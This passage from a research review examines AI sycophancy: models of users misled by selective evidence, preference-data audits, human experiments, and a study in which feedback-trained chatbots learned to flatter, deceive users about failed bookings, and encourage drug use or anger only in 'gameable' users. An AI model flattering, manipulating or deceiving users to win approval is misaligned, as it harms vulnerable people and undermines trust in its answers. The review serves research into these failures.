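4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the report is real and randomly chosen.

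The user starts out 50 percent sure of the wrong answer, and Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophe if the user ever becomes 99 percent sure of it. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a catastrophe requires twelve more reports for the wrong answer than for the right one. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is below 1 percent. In simulations, the catastrophe rate was already significantly higher when the chatbot was sycophantic in one round out of ten, and it reached 50 percent when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm than a sycophantic one.

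Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the danger but didn't eliminate it. When the user voices the wrong opinion, an honest but always sycophantic chatbot can find real evidence for it 64 percent of the time, because only one of its two pieces of evidence has to point that way. When the user voices the right opinion, it can find support 84 percent of the time. If the user's belief in the truth is at 50 percent, 60 percent of the facts the chatbot reports point to the truth, the same share as from an impartial chatbot. But if that belief falls below about 29 percent, which takes only three more reports for the wrong side than for the right one, most of the true facts the user hears point away from the truth.

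Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and use its behaviour to estimate how often it is. These users went wrong much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot's reports. The chatbot that only selected among true facts was more dangerous to these users than the one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

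The paper describes the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist spiraling. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot can't spiral at all, though they can't learn from it either. The simulated user also has no other source of information for 100 rounds. The chatbot's sycophancy is an assumption of the model, which doesn't include training or ratings.

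### From advisers to learned rewards

Prendergast's worker and Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlets slant their reports because they expect to gain from it. A reward model has no such strategy, but fitting it to ratings that follow a person's prior beliefs is enough to make it favour agreement.

Suppose a user who is 80 percent sure of A sees two equally convincing answers, one for A and one for B. The answers cancel out as evidence, so the user still thinks A is 80 percent likely. If they pick the answer for A 80 percent of the time, to match that belief, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If they always pick the answer they think is more likely to be right, they will pick the one that agrees with them every time.

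Light tuning on the approval of a truthful, well-informed user can make an assistant more accurate, but heavy tuning can make it repeat the user's mistakes. If the user is right on 80 percent of such questions, and the assistant starts out right on 90 percent of them whether or not the user is right, then tuning at β = 1, in the notation of the previous section, multiplies the assistant's odds on A by the user's odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule combines two independent opinions in the same way, and the assistant's accuracy rises to 92 percent. Tuning at β = 5 counts the user's opinion five times. Accuracy falls to 80 percent, and when the user is wrong, the assistant repeats the mistake 99 percent of the time.

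Repeated use could strengthen the effect. If selective answers make the user 95 percent sure of a false belief instead of 80 percent, the reward gap on that question rises from 1.39 to 2.94, so continued training on their ratings would push the system harder toward agreement in the next round. This is an inference from combining the models, since neither Batista and Griffiths nor Chandra and colleagues include a reward that changes with the user's ratings.

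Competition between answers may not help much. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce bias. But Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, show that competing for rank can itself make employees agree too much with preconceived notions. Training on pairs of answers looks more like the tournament, because an answer gains only by beating another, and both often come from the same policy.

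The advisers in these models mostly assert things, whereas an assistant can give reasons. If an answer includes a proof, working code or a source, and the user checks it, they can rate the answer on what they found instead of what they expected. The rating then resembles one given after the outcome is known, and the advantage of agreeing with the user shrinks or disappears. The evidence must also be representative, as the example of the honest but selective chatbot shows.

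The advantage also disappears for a user with no opinion, as the first row of the table of ratings shows, and it can reverse for one who values surprise. In the 80 percent example, an adviser's "B" has a 43 percent chance of being right, compared with 92 percent for "A". But the user was going to act on A anyway, so hearing "A" doesn't change what they do. If we subtract one point for checking B and add ten for discovering in time that B is true, the contradiction is worth 3.3 points on average. A user who rates answers by how much they helped would therefore reward the contradiction, even though the same user would reward agreement if they rated answers by how likely they are to be correct.

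## What recorded ratings reward

If people judge answers partly by their own opinions, their past choices should favour answers that agree with them. Developers have published large collections of these choices, and researchers have checked which answers people tend to choose.

### Agreement as one feature among many

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset for which the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was better written, and which agreed more with the user's stated or implied views. The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in score split into named parts:

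P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α1 · φ1 + α2 · φ2 + … + α23 · φ23).

Here φ1 is 1 if answer A has more of the first feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and α1 is the weight raters in general give that feature. The formula predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, having more of any one feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50 percent to at most about 56 percent. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped, and because the formula includes it, the effect of agreement isn't just a result of users being right, at least if GPT-4 labeled truthfulness correctly. But the question given to GPT-4 about agreement covered the user's preferences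 as well as their beliefs, so an answer could also score as agreeing because it did what the user wanted.

Sharma and colleagues also collected new choices from crowdworkers on 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers per pair chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that endorsed the misconception. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 drafts. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. They still tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They weren't the users who held these beliefs, and someone who already believes a misconception may be less likely to choose the correction.

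The reward model used to train Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 behaved similarly. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 percent of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95 percent of the time. This suggests that a correction can score below an endorsement because it is curt, even if the reward model usually scores explained corrections higher.

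Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing a factual answer to suit the user and repeating the user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating the user's mistakes became more common, as did slanting feedback toward what the user liked. The assistant was already sycophantic before this training began, so the ratings can't be the only cause.

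### Checking whether the user is right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Himaghna Bhattacharjee, Yasha Sheynin and colleagues at Meta built a grader to tell sycophancy from warranted agreement. The grader is a language model (Gemini 3 Flash in the main results) and works in two phases.

The grader first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. For example, "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, and "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. The grader also notes how open the user seems to correction and how much harm could come from wrongly agreeing with the user or wrongly challenging them.

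It then rates how the answer treats each claim, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Fixed rules combine this agreeability score with the validity label. Failing to challenge a claim that needed correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback. An answer can agree inappropriately without telling the user they're right. For example, if someone asks which antibiotic to take for a cold, an answer that just names one accepts the false premise that antibiotics treat colds.

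Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority on 275 answers, or 92 percent. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so the grader probably overstates how common sycophancy is. On 99 further examples, it matched an expert judgement 92 times.

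These checks cover the flag for inappropriate agreement but not the agreeability score, which is less reliable. When two other language models graded the same pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, they matched the main grader on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the answers were tied, only 54 and 61 percent of the time. Still, with all three graders, the preferred answers were more agreeable on average in every dataset.

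### How often the more agreeable answer wins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to conversations from three datasets, where each conversation contained at least one claim. The crowdworkers in HH-RLHF judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, who compare answers that usually come from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose the best of four answers, and the researchers converted these choices into pairs.

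The table gives their net margin, which is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other minus how often it was less agreeable. The last three columns, calculated from their figures, leave out pairs in which the answers didn't differ.

| Dataset | Net margin, in points | Pairs tied on agreeability | Wins for the more agreeable answer | Wins for the only answer with inappropriate agreement | Wins for the only answer with inappropriate pushback |
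|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 40% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 52% | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 70% | 52% | 50% | 39% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference positive but weak, and conclude that it undermines the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But the net margins are small partly because so many pairs tie. A reward model learns about agreement mainly from pairs that differ, and among those the preference is not negligible. If the agreeing response had the same 55 percent chance of winning in all of Chatbot Arena's mixed pairs, the reward gap would be about 0.21. Tuning at β = 5 would then raise the policy's rate of agreement in the earlier example from 30 to 56 percent.

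This is a rough illustration because the audit, unlike the 2023 analysis, doesn't control for other qualities of the answers. The more agreeable answer in a Chatbot Arena pair may have come from a model that also writes better.

The voters' dislike of unwarranted challenges was stronger. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers wrongly challenged the user, that answer lost about three times out of four. The voters were right to reject these answers, but a reward model could learn from such votes that challenging users is bad in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly warn that data full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. They didn't test this by training a model on the data.

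### Where agreement wins

The margin depends on the kind of claim, and much of the preference appears where agreement is appropriate:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
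| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

The margin of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying number in the audit. It suggests that people who were wrong about a moral question or a quarrel particularly liked being told they were right. But the researchers required only 100 comparisons to report a slice. If this slice barely exceeds that, and half the pairs are ties, the margin of error is about 13 points in either direction. Chatbot Arena conversations also averaged two or three claims, and the labels appear to describe whole conversations, so the invalid claim in some of them may not have been the moral one.

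The user's attitude mattered too. Chatbot Arena users who made valid claims and seemed closed to correction preferred the more agreeable answer by 21.8 points. Those who made invalid claims but invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points. On average, people who ask for criticism may therefore want it.

Higher stakes did not reliably make people more careful. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points in low-stakes conversations to 2.9 in high-stakes ones, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

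### Who was judging

Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to the feedback a personalized assistant would receive, because its voters are members of the public judging answers to their own requests. The large margin on invalid moral claims fits the claim by Shapira and colleagues that feedback is more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts.

However, annotators for Community Alignment also mostly judged answers to prompts they had written themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, describes annotators who started with supplied prompts and then wrote their own. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), only about 2 percent of the conversations began with a supplied prompt. Yet the preference for agreement almost disappears in this dataset, so judging answers to one's own prompts can't be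 enough to produce a strong preference for agreement.

The datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of author-coupling. Community Alignment's annotators were hired through a data-labelling platform and told to rank answers by their own preferences, values and interests. They talked more about themselves and about moral questions, and Chatbot Arena had the most users who seemed closed to correction. Language doesn't explain the difference, since Community Alignment's margin is only 0.7 points in English.

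Even within Community Alignment, the margin varied around its near-zero average. Among annotators in the United States, it was 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, where agreement is least defensible, and −14.2 points on contested claims about themselves. The 10.1-point figure comes from only about 125 choices, so it could easily change with more data.

### From the average to one person

Very different groups of users could produce an average like Chatbot Arena's 59 percent. Everyone might pick the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time. Or three people in ten might pick it 90 percent of the time, while the rest slightly prefer the less agreeable answer and pick the more agreeable one 46 percent of the time. As with Carol and Dan, personal reward models would turn this difference into different assistants. If these choices are all between agreement and correction, and each assistant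 again starts out agreeing 30 percent of the time, tuning at β = 1 would raise that to 38 percent for everyone in the first group. In the second group, three assistants in ten would agree 79 percent of the time and the others 27 percent.

Telling such groups apart requires many ratings from each person. Chatbot Arena has few per person, but the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is another candidate. It targets value-laden and controversial subjects, and its participants also judged answers to their own prompts. Participants scored answers from 1 to 100 instead of just picking the best, so their ratings can also show how much more they liked an answer that agreed with them.

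Some evidence suggests that individual raters differ in ways a model can learn. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break data into separate features, to find what people's choices depend on without specifying the features in advance. On the Community Alignment dataset, they then learned how much weight each annotator gave to subjective features, and these weights improved predictions of that annotator's choices. This doesn't establish that people differ in how much they reward agreement, because differences in taste for tone or format could produce the same improvement. The small or absent gains from personalization on PRISM, described in earlier sections, also leave this question open.

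Bhattacharjee and colleagues report margins for datasets and types of claim, not for individual annotators, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much one annotator's record could reveal. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from Community Alignment and found claims in 10,964. If they drew the full 50,000, about 15 of the median annotator's 67 comparisons involve a claim. Each comparison yields three pairs of answers, and the answers differ in agreeability in 30 percent of pairs, which leaves about 13 informative pairs for that annotator. Even if those pairs were independent, someone like Carol, who prefers the more agreeable answer 60 percent of the time, would have a 23 percent chance of picking the less agreeable answer in most of them.

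It is easy to misclassify a person from one record, but many records together could still show how much people vary. If everyone had the same tendency, chance alone would give their individual percentages a standard deviation of about 14 points. A wider spread would be evidence of real differences, and researchers could estimate the size of those differences without knowing exactly where any one person falls.

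They would also have to allow for people's inconsistency. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated ratings help to separate disagreement between people from change within one person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many recorded ratings express no genuine preference, and that developers should distinguish people who disagree from people who have no settled view. This distinction matters for a personalized reward model because ten arbitrary choices that happen to favour agreement look the same as ten choices by someone who wants agreement.

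## Experiments on whether people approve of agreement

We can't tell from recorded ratings whether people chose an answer because it agreed with them or because it was better in other ways. Experiments can help by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ in how much they agree. In one 2026 experiment, people preferred a sycophantic adviser and became more certain that they were right. In another, people slightly disliked extra sycophancy, and talking to an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot moved them away from their first inclinations. The experiments compared different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Whether people reward agreement is also a separate question from whether it changes what they believe or do.

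### Approval or condemnation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels posted to an online forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took the writer's side or explained why the writer was at fault. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

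In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. People who discussed their own conflicts rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also reported 8 percent more trust in its competence and 9 percent more in its integrity, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13 percent higher.

If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who used the sycophantic chatbot gives the higher quality rating about 59 percent of the time, a rough estimate based on the confidence interval for quality. This is close to how often the more agreeable answer won in the Chatbot Arena data. But each participant used only one chatbot, so we can't tell how often a person who tried both would prefer the sycophantic one.

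A friendly tone doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded like a warm friend or a neutral machine, and the tone had no significant effect on rated quality. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". They may not have noticed that they were rewarding agreement, which fits the models in which people judge an adviser by their own opinion.

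However, the third experiment compared two extremes. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so neither had to weigh the case. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the first chatbot was right to support them and the second condemned them unfairly. The experiment shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but they might like a balanced answer just as much as approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

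### A balanced alternative

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a challenging one that questioned the user's views and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. They gave all three the same instructions on tone and format. In one of their studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each chatbot, without labels and in random order, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

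This is good evidence that many people reward agreement even when a balanced answer is available, but 45 percent picked one of the other two chatbots. If those choices reflect stable tastes, personal reward models would make these people's assistants diverge, as with Carol and Dan. But each person chose only once, so we can't tell whether their tastes are stable.

The preference also persisted with repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no AI. Those with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day for three weeks. Participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and understanding than the other two, and they felt slightly more understood by it over time.

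In another of their studies, 391 people rated the kinds of support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored clearly higher than the neutral one on emotional support and on making people feel good about themselves, but not on practical advice or new perspectives. So people who give such a conversation a thumbs-up may be responding more to comfort than to information.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In their first study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Participants rated the strongly sycophantic version 4.47 out of 5 for respect and the accuracy-first version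 3.66. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other, and trusted it less than the one with no special instructions.

Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 9 percent. But the participants never saw these mistakes, and their own discussions were about questions with no agreed answer, so, as Naveed and Fain point out, they didn't knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. They may also have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement rather than the disagreement itself, because its instructions changed both.

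### More agreement than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want even more agreement than ordinary chatbots provide. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30 common in economics experiments, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much money to share with a stranger, or how much tax somebody owes. Most of the decisions had real money at stake. For each one, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

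The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 raised more supporting than opposing considerations, and sycophancy had not clearly increased since 2024.

Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. About 65 percent wanted to use the same chatbot again, and extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a drop that was significant only at the 10 percent level. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the share by about five points.

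These differences look contradictory only if we ignore where each comparison starts:

| What people discussed | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Change in rating with more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own conflicts | Told to condemn | Told to approve | +0.46 of 7 (quality) |
| Policy questions | Told to put accuracy first | Ordinary | +0.64 of 5 (satisfaction) |
| Policy questions | Ordinary | Strongly sycophantic | −0.12 of 5 (satisfaction, not significant) |
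| Economic decisions | Ordinary | More sycophantic | −0.07 of 5 (usefulness) |

Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so their experiment roughly compared an ordinary chatbot with a condemning one. The ratings are consistent with a curve that rises steeply from criticism to the usual level of agreement, then flattens or falls slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. This could be because developers tuned the models on approval, but the experiment can't establish the cause.

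The curve is inferred from results on different tasks and questions. The third row is also imprecise, because each version had only about 50 users. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect much more precisely, with about 10,000 conversations. But their users were solving economic problems, and people may want more validation when they talk about a quarrel.

If the curve is real, a reward model that learned it correctly would stop rewarding further agreement once an answer was as agreeable as people like. But a personal reward model with a single weight on agreement can't represent the curve unless the agreement score itself levels off. If most of the user's choices were between critical and ordinary answers, the model would learn a positive weight and wrongly predict that flattery would score even higher than ordinary answers. Similarly, the model trained on simulated raters who liked short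 summaries ended up writing empty ones.

### Choosing a like-minded fact-checker

People can also express approval by choosing a source before it has said anything. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that checked political headlines. One had to search left-leaning news outlets and reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other was its right-leaning equivalent. Both also had to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible.

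In one of two experiments by He and colleagues, 293 Americans picked a chatbot after reading a list of example outlets for each. Most partisans picked the one closer to their own views. Among liberals, 89 percent picked the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75 percent of moderates, while 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. He and colleagues also cite preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who found a similar pattern on the social network X, where Republicans tend to ask Grok rather than the more neutral Perplexity.

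These choices are weaker evidence about approval of answers. A liberal might have picked the left-leaning chatbot because they expected it to be more accurate or recognized its sources. In a personalized assistant, such a choice could still reveal the user's politics and affect later answers.

Both like-minded chatbots still labelled most headlines correctly, between 80 and 91 percent depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true, so neither mainly told people what they wanted to hear. This supports Gârbacea's proposal to let style vary between users while keeping facts the same, at least for headlines that independent fact-checkers have already examined.

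### Does agreement change people's minds?

In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, participants who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than those who talked to the condemning one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 percent less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologizing or changing their own behaviour. In the imagined quarrels, participants were 21 to 28 percent less willing to do so.

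But without a neutral chatbot or a group that received no advice, we can't tell which chatbot caused the difference. Approval may have made people more self-righteous, or condemnation may have made them more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate study with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This suggests that condemnation may have caused part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone isn't the same as being unwilling to apologize.

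Results for certainty were similar. In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people became less confident after 14 percent of conversations with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4 percent for the ordinary one. But the overall difference in lost confidence was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants also changed their opinion ratings about equally often with all four versions.

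Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political attitudes in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Naveed and Fain report that agreeable conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and list the study among those in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic responses. Conlon and Schwardmann add that standard models had no effect on attitudes towards the study's four polarized issues, while models explicitly made sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes shifted them. As with approval, the result depends on whether a study tests ordinary or exaggerated agreement.

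Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment had the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, a group that decided without AI. In that group, the average choices of people with opposite leanings were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. This surprised most researchers, since 82 percent of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it. (With confidence replacing the choices in three yes-or-no tasks, where extra noise alone could narrow the gap, the reduction was 0.13.)

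A chatbot can favour the user's leaning and still weaken it because it also provides information. More than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised opposed the user's leaning, and users may not have thought of them. On tasks with a right answer, talking to it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without AI. The extra sycophancy therefore pushed people toward their leanings by about 0.18 standard deviations compared with the ordinary chatbot, but this only cancelled the effect of the information. The more sycophantic version also made users more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did, although it improved their accuracy less.

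In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, an ordinary chatbot made people more confident without helping them find the rule. These people had little evidence beyond the sequences the chatbot chose, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a full description of each decision, and the chatbot gave them reasons on both sides.

A quarrel with a friend may be closer to the number puzzle than to an investment decision, because the chatbot has only the user's side of the story. Money also gives people a reason to care about being right, whereas in a quarrel they may want to protect their self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar effects in moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks were decisions such as how much to give a stranger, not judgements about the participant's own past behaviour. They acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved.

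People can also like an agreeable adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The rest decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, either alone or after chatting with ChatGPT or a human adviser. ChatGPT affirmed what the person planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers. Participants judged ChatGPT more trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations were £26 with its advice, £28 with human advice and £30 with none, and none of the differences was significant. The study was too small to rule out that ChatGPT lowered donations by as much as £10. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, so its higher ratings may not be due to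 agreement alone.

In the fact-checking experiments, a chatbot didn't have to agree with people's politics to change their minds. People's trust in a headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by about as much when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false. A like-minded chatbot was slightly more persuasive on true headlines that were politically distant from the user, but its politics made no clear difference on false ones.

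### Ratings without learning

In the experiments with sycophantic and critical chatbots, the researchers decided in advance how agreeable each version would be. None of these studies trained a model on a participant's own ratings, so none tested whether a personalized assistant becomes more agreeable over time. Even in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the system reset the chat history after each conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann let a few participants choose which chatbot to use in a later task, but the chatbot didn't learn from the choice.

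The experiments therefore measure how a person might reward a given level of agreement, but not where repeated training would lead. If someone's approval stops rising beyond ordinary agreement, accurate training on their ratings might stop there too. But the level they like best could change as they get used to the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of such a change. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask their friends and family. If people come to expect the same affirmation from everyone, they may give lower ratings to an assistant that stops providing it.

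## What training on user feedback has produced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models over many rounds on the approval of users simulated by another language model. The trained models encouraged some users to take drugs or steal, and could do so while giving other users sensible advice.

### Training on simulated thumbs

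Williams and colleagues set up four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as anger, gambling or drug use, and often what they are tempted to do.
- In political questions, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that sound neutral but reveal a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right outlook.
- In action advice, an undecided user asks whether to do something harmful, such as skipping their medication, and later reports how it went.
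- In booking assistance, a user asks for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails. The chatbot sees the error and the user doesn't.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked with many simulated users, who rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with KTO, which makes thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely. Like DPO, KTO needs no separate reward model, but it learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

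Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a chef who promised his wife he would stay clean after an overdose asks whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model calls it "a great idea". On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view it inferred from the question, and its average rating rose from 6.8 to 9.6. Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful when Williams and colleagues trained them in the same way.

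This happened faster than the formal results might suggest. A policy that almost never gives a certain kind of answer should change little unless the optimization pressure is strong, but repeated training can build up that pressure because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. Suppose a model encourages a harmful urge once in a thousand answers, and each round triples the odds. After six rounds it does so in 42 percent of answers, and after ten rounds in 98 percent.

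What the model learned in one setting sometimes carried over to another. Training on therapy talk alone raised the average rating on political questions to 9.6, as high as training on political questions did. But a model trained on political questions did hardly better than the original at therapy talk. If personal assistants behave similarly, the ratings someone gives while complaining about their family could change what the assistant tells them about politics.

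### Different answers for different users

In the therapy-talk experiments described so far, every simulated user approved when the chatbot supported their harmful urges. Many real people wouldn't, so Williams and colleagues also trained models on a mix of users. Some, whom they called "gameable", rewarded this support, while the rest rewarded appropriate advice. Each conversation began with a stored note about the user, much like a commercial assistant's memory. The notes described gameable users as easily persuaded by the chatbot and the others as independent.

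The average ratings, out of 10, show how well each model pleased the two groups:

| Training on therapy talk | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| All users gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 percent of users gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The model trained only on gameable users pleased them but displeased everyone else. When 2 percent of users were gameable, training raised the ratings from both groups, because the model learned to tell them apart and give harmful answers only to the gameable users. The targeting looks incomplete, since gameable users' ratings rose only about half as much as when the model was trained on them alone. But a developer tracking the average rating across all users would have seen it rise from 6.7 to 7.1 and might well have considered the update an improvement.

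Williams and colleagues give this model's replies to two versions of the same man. Mateo, a restaurant owner, writes that he has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and that he needs to control his anger before he loses everything. When the note describes him as receptive to feedback, the model offers to help him find the causes of his stress. When it describes him as suggestible, the model tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should yell at them more often.

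A test that only counts how often an assistant endorses its user's views would miss both the harmful flattery in the second answer and the lie about the failed booking. The flattery doesn't endorse Mateo's view, since he had just said that his anger was the problem, and the lie doesn't endorse an opinion.

In further experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about personality. It therefore needed only a clue that predicted who would approve, even one unrelated to vulnerability. A user embedding or a personal adapter would give a model such a clue about every user.

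When the model had only weak clues about which users were gameable, it also behaved harmfully with others. In the two hardest versions, it had no notes and had to rely on subtle differences in what people wrote, or on how they replied during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with users who didn't want that kind of answer. A personalized assistant that misjudges its user from a few ratings could make the same mistake.

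### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

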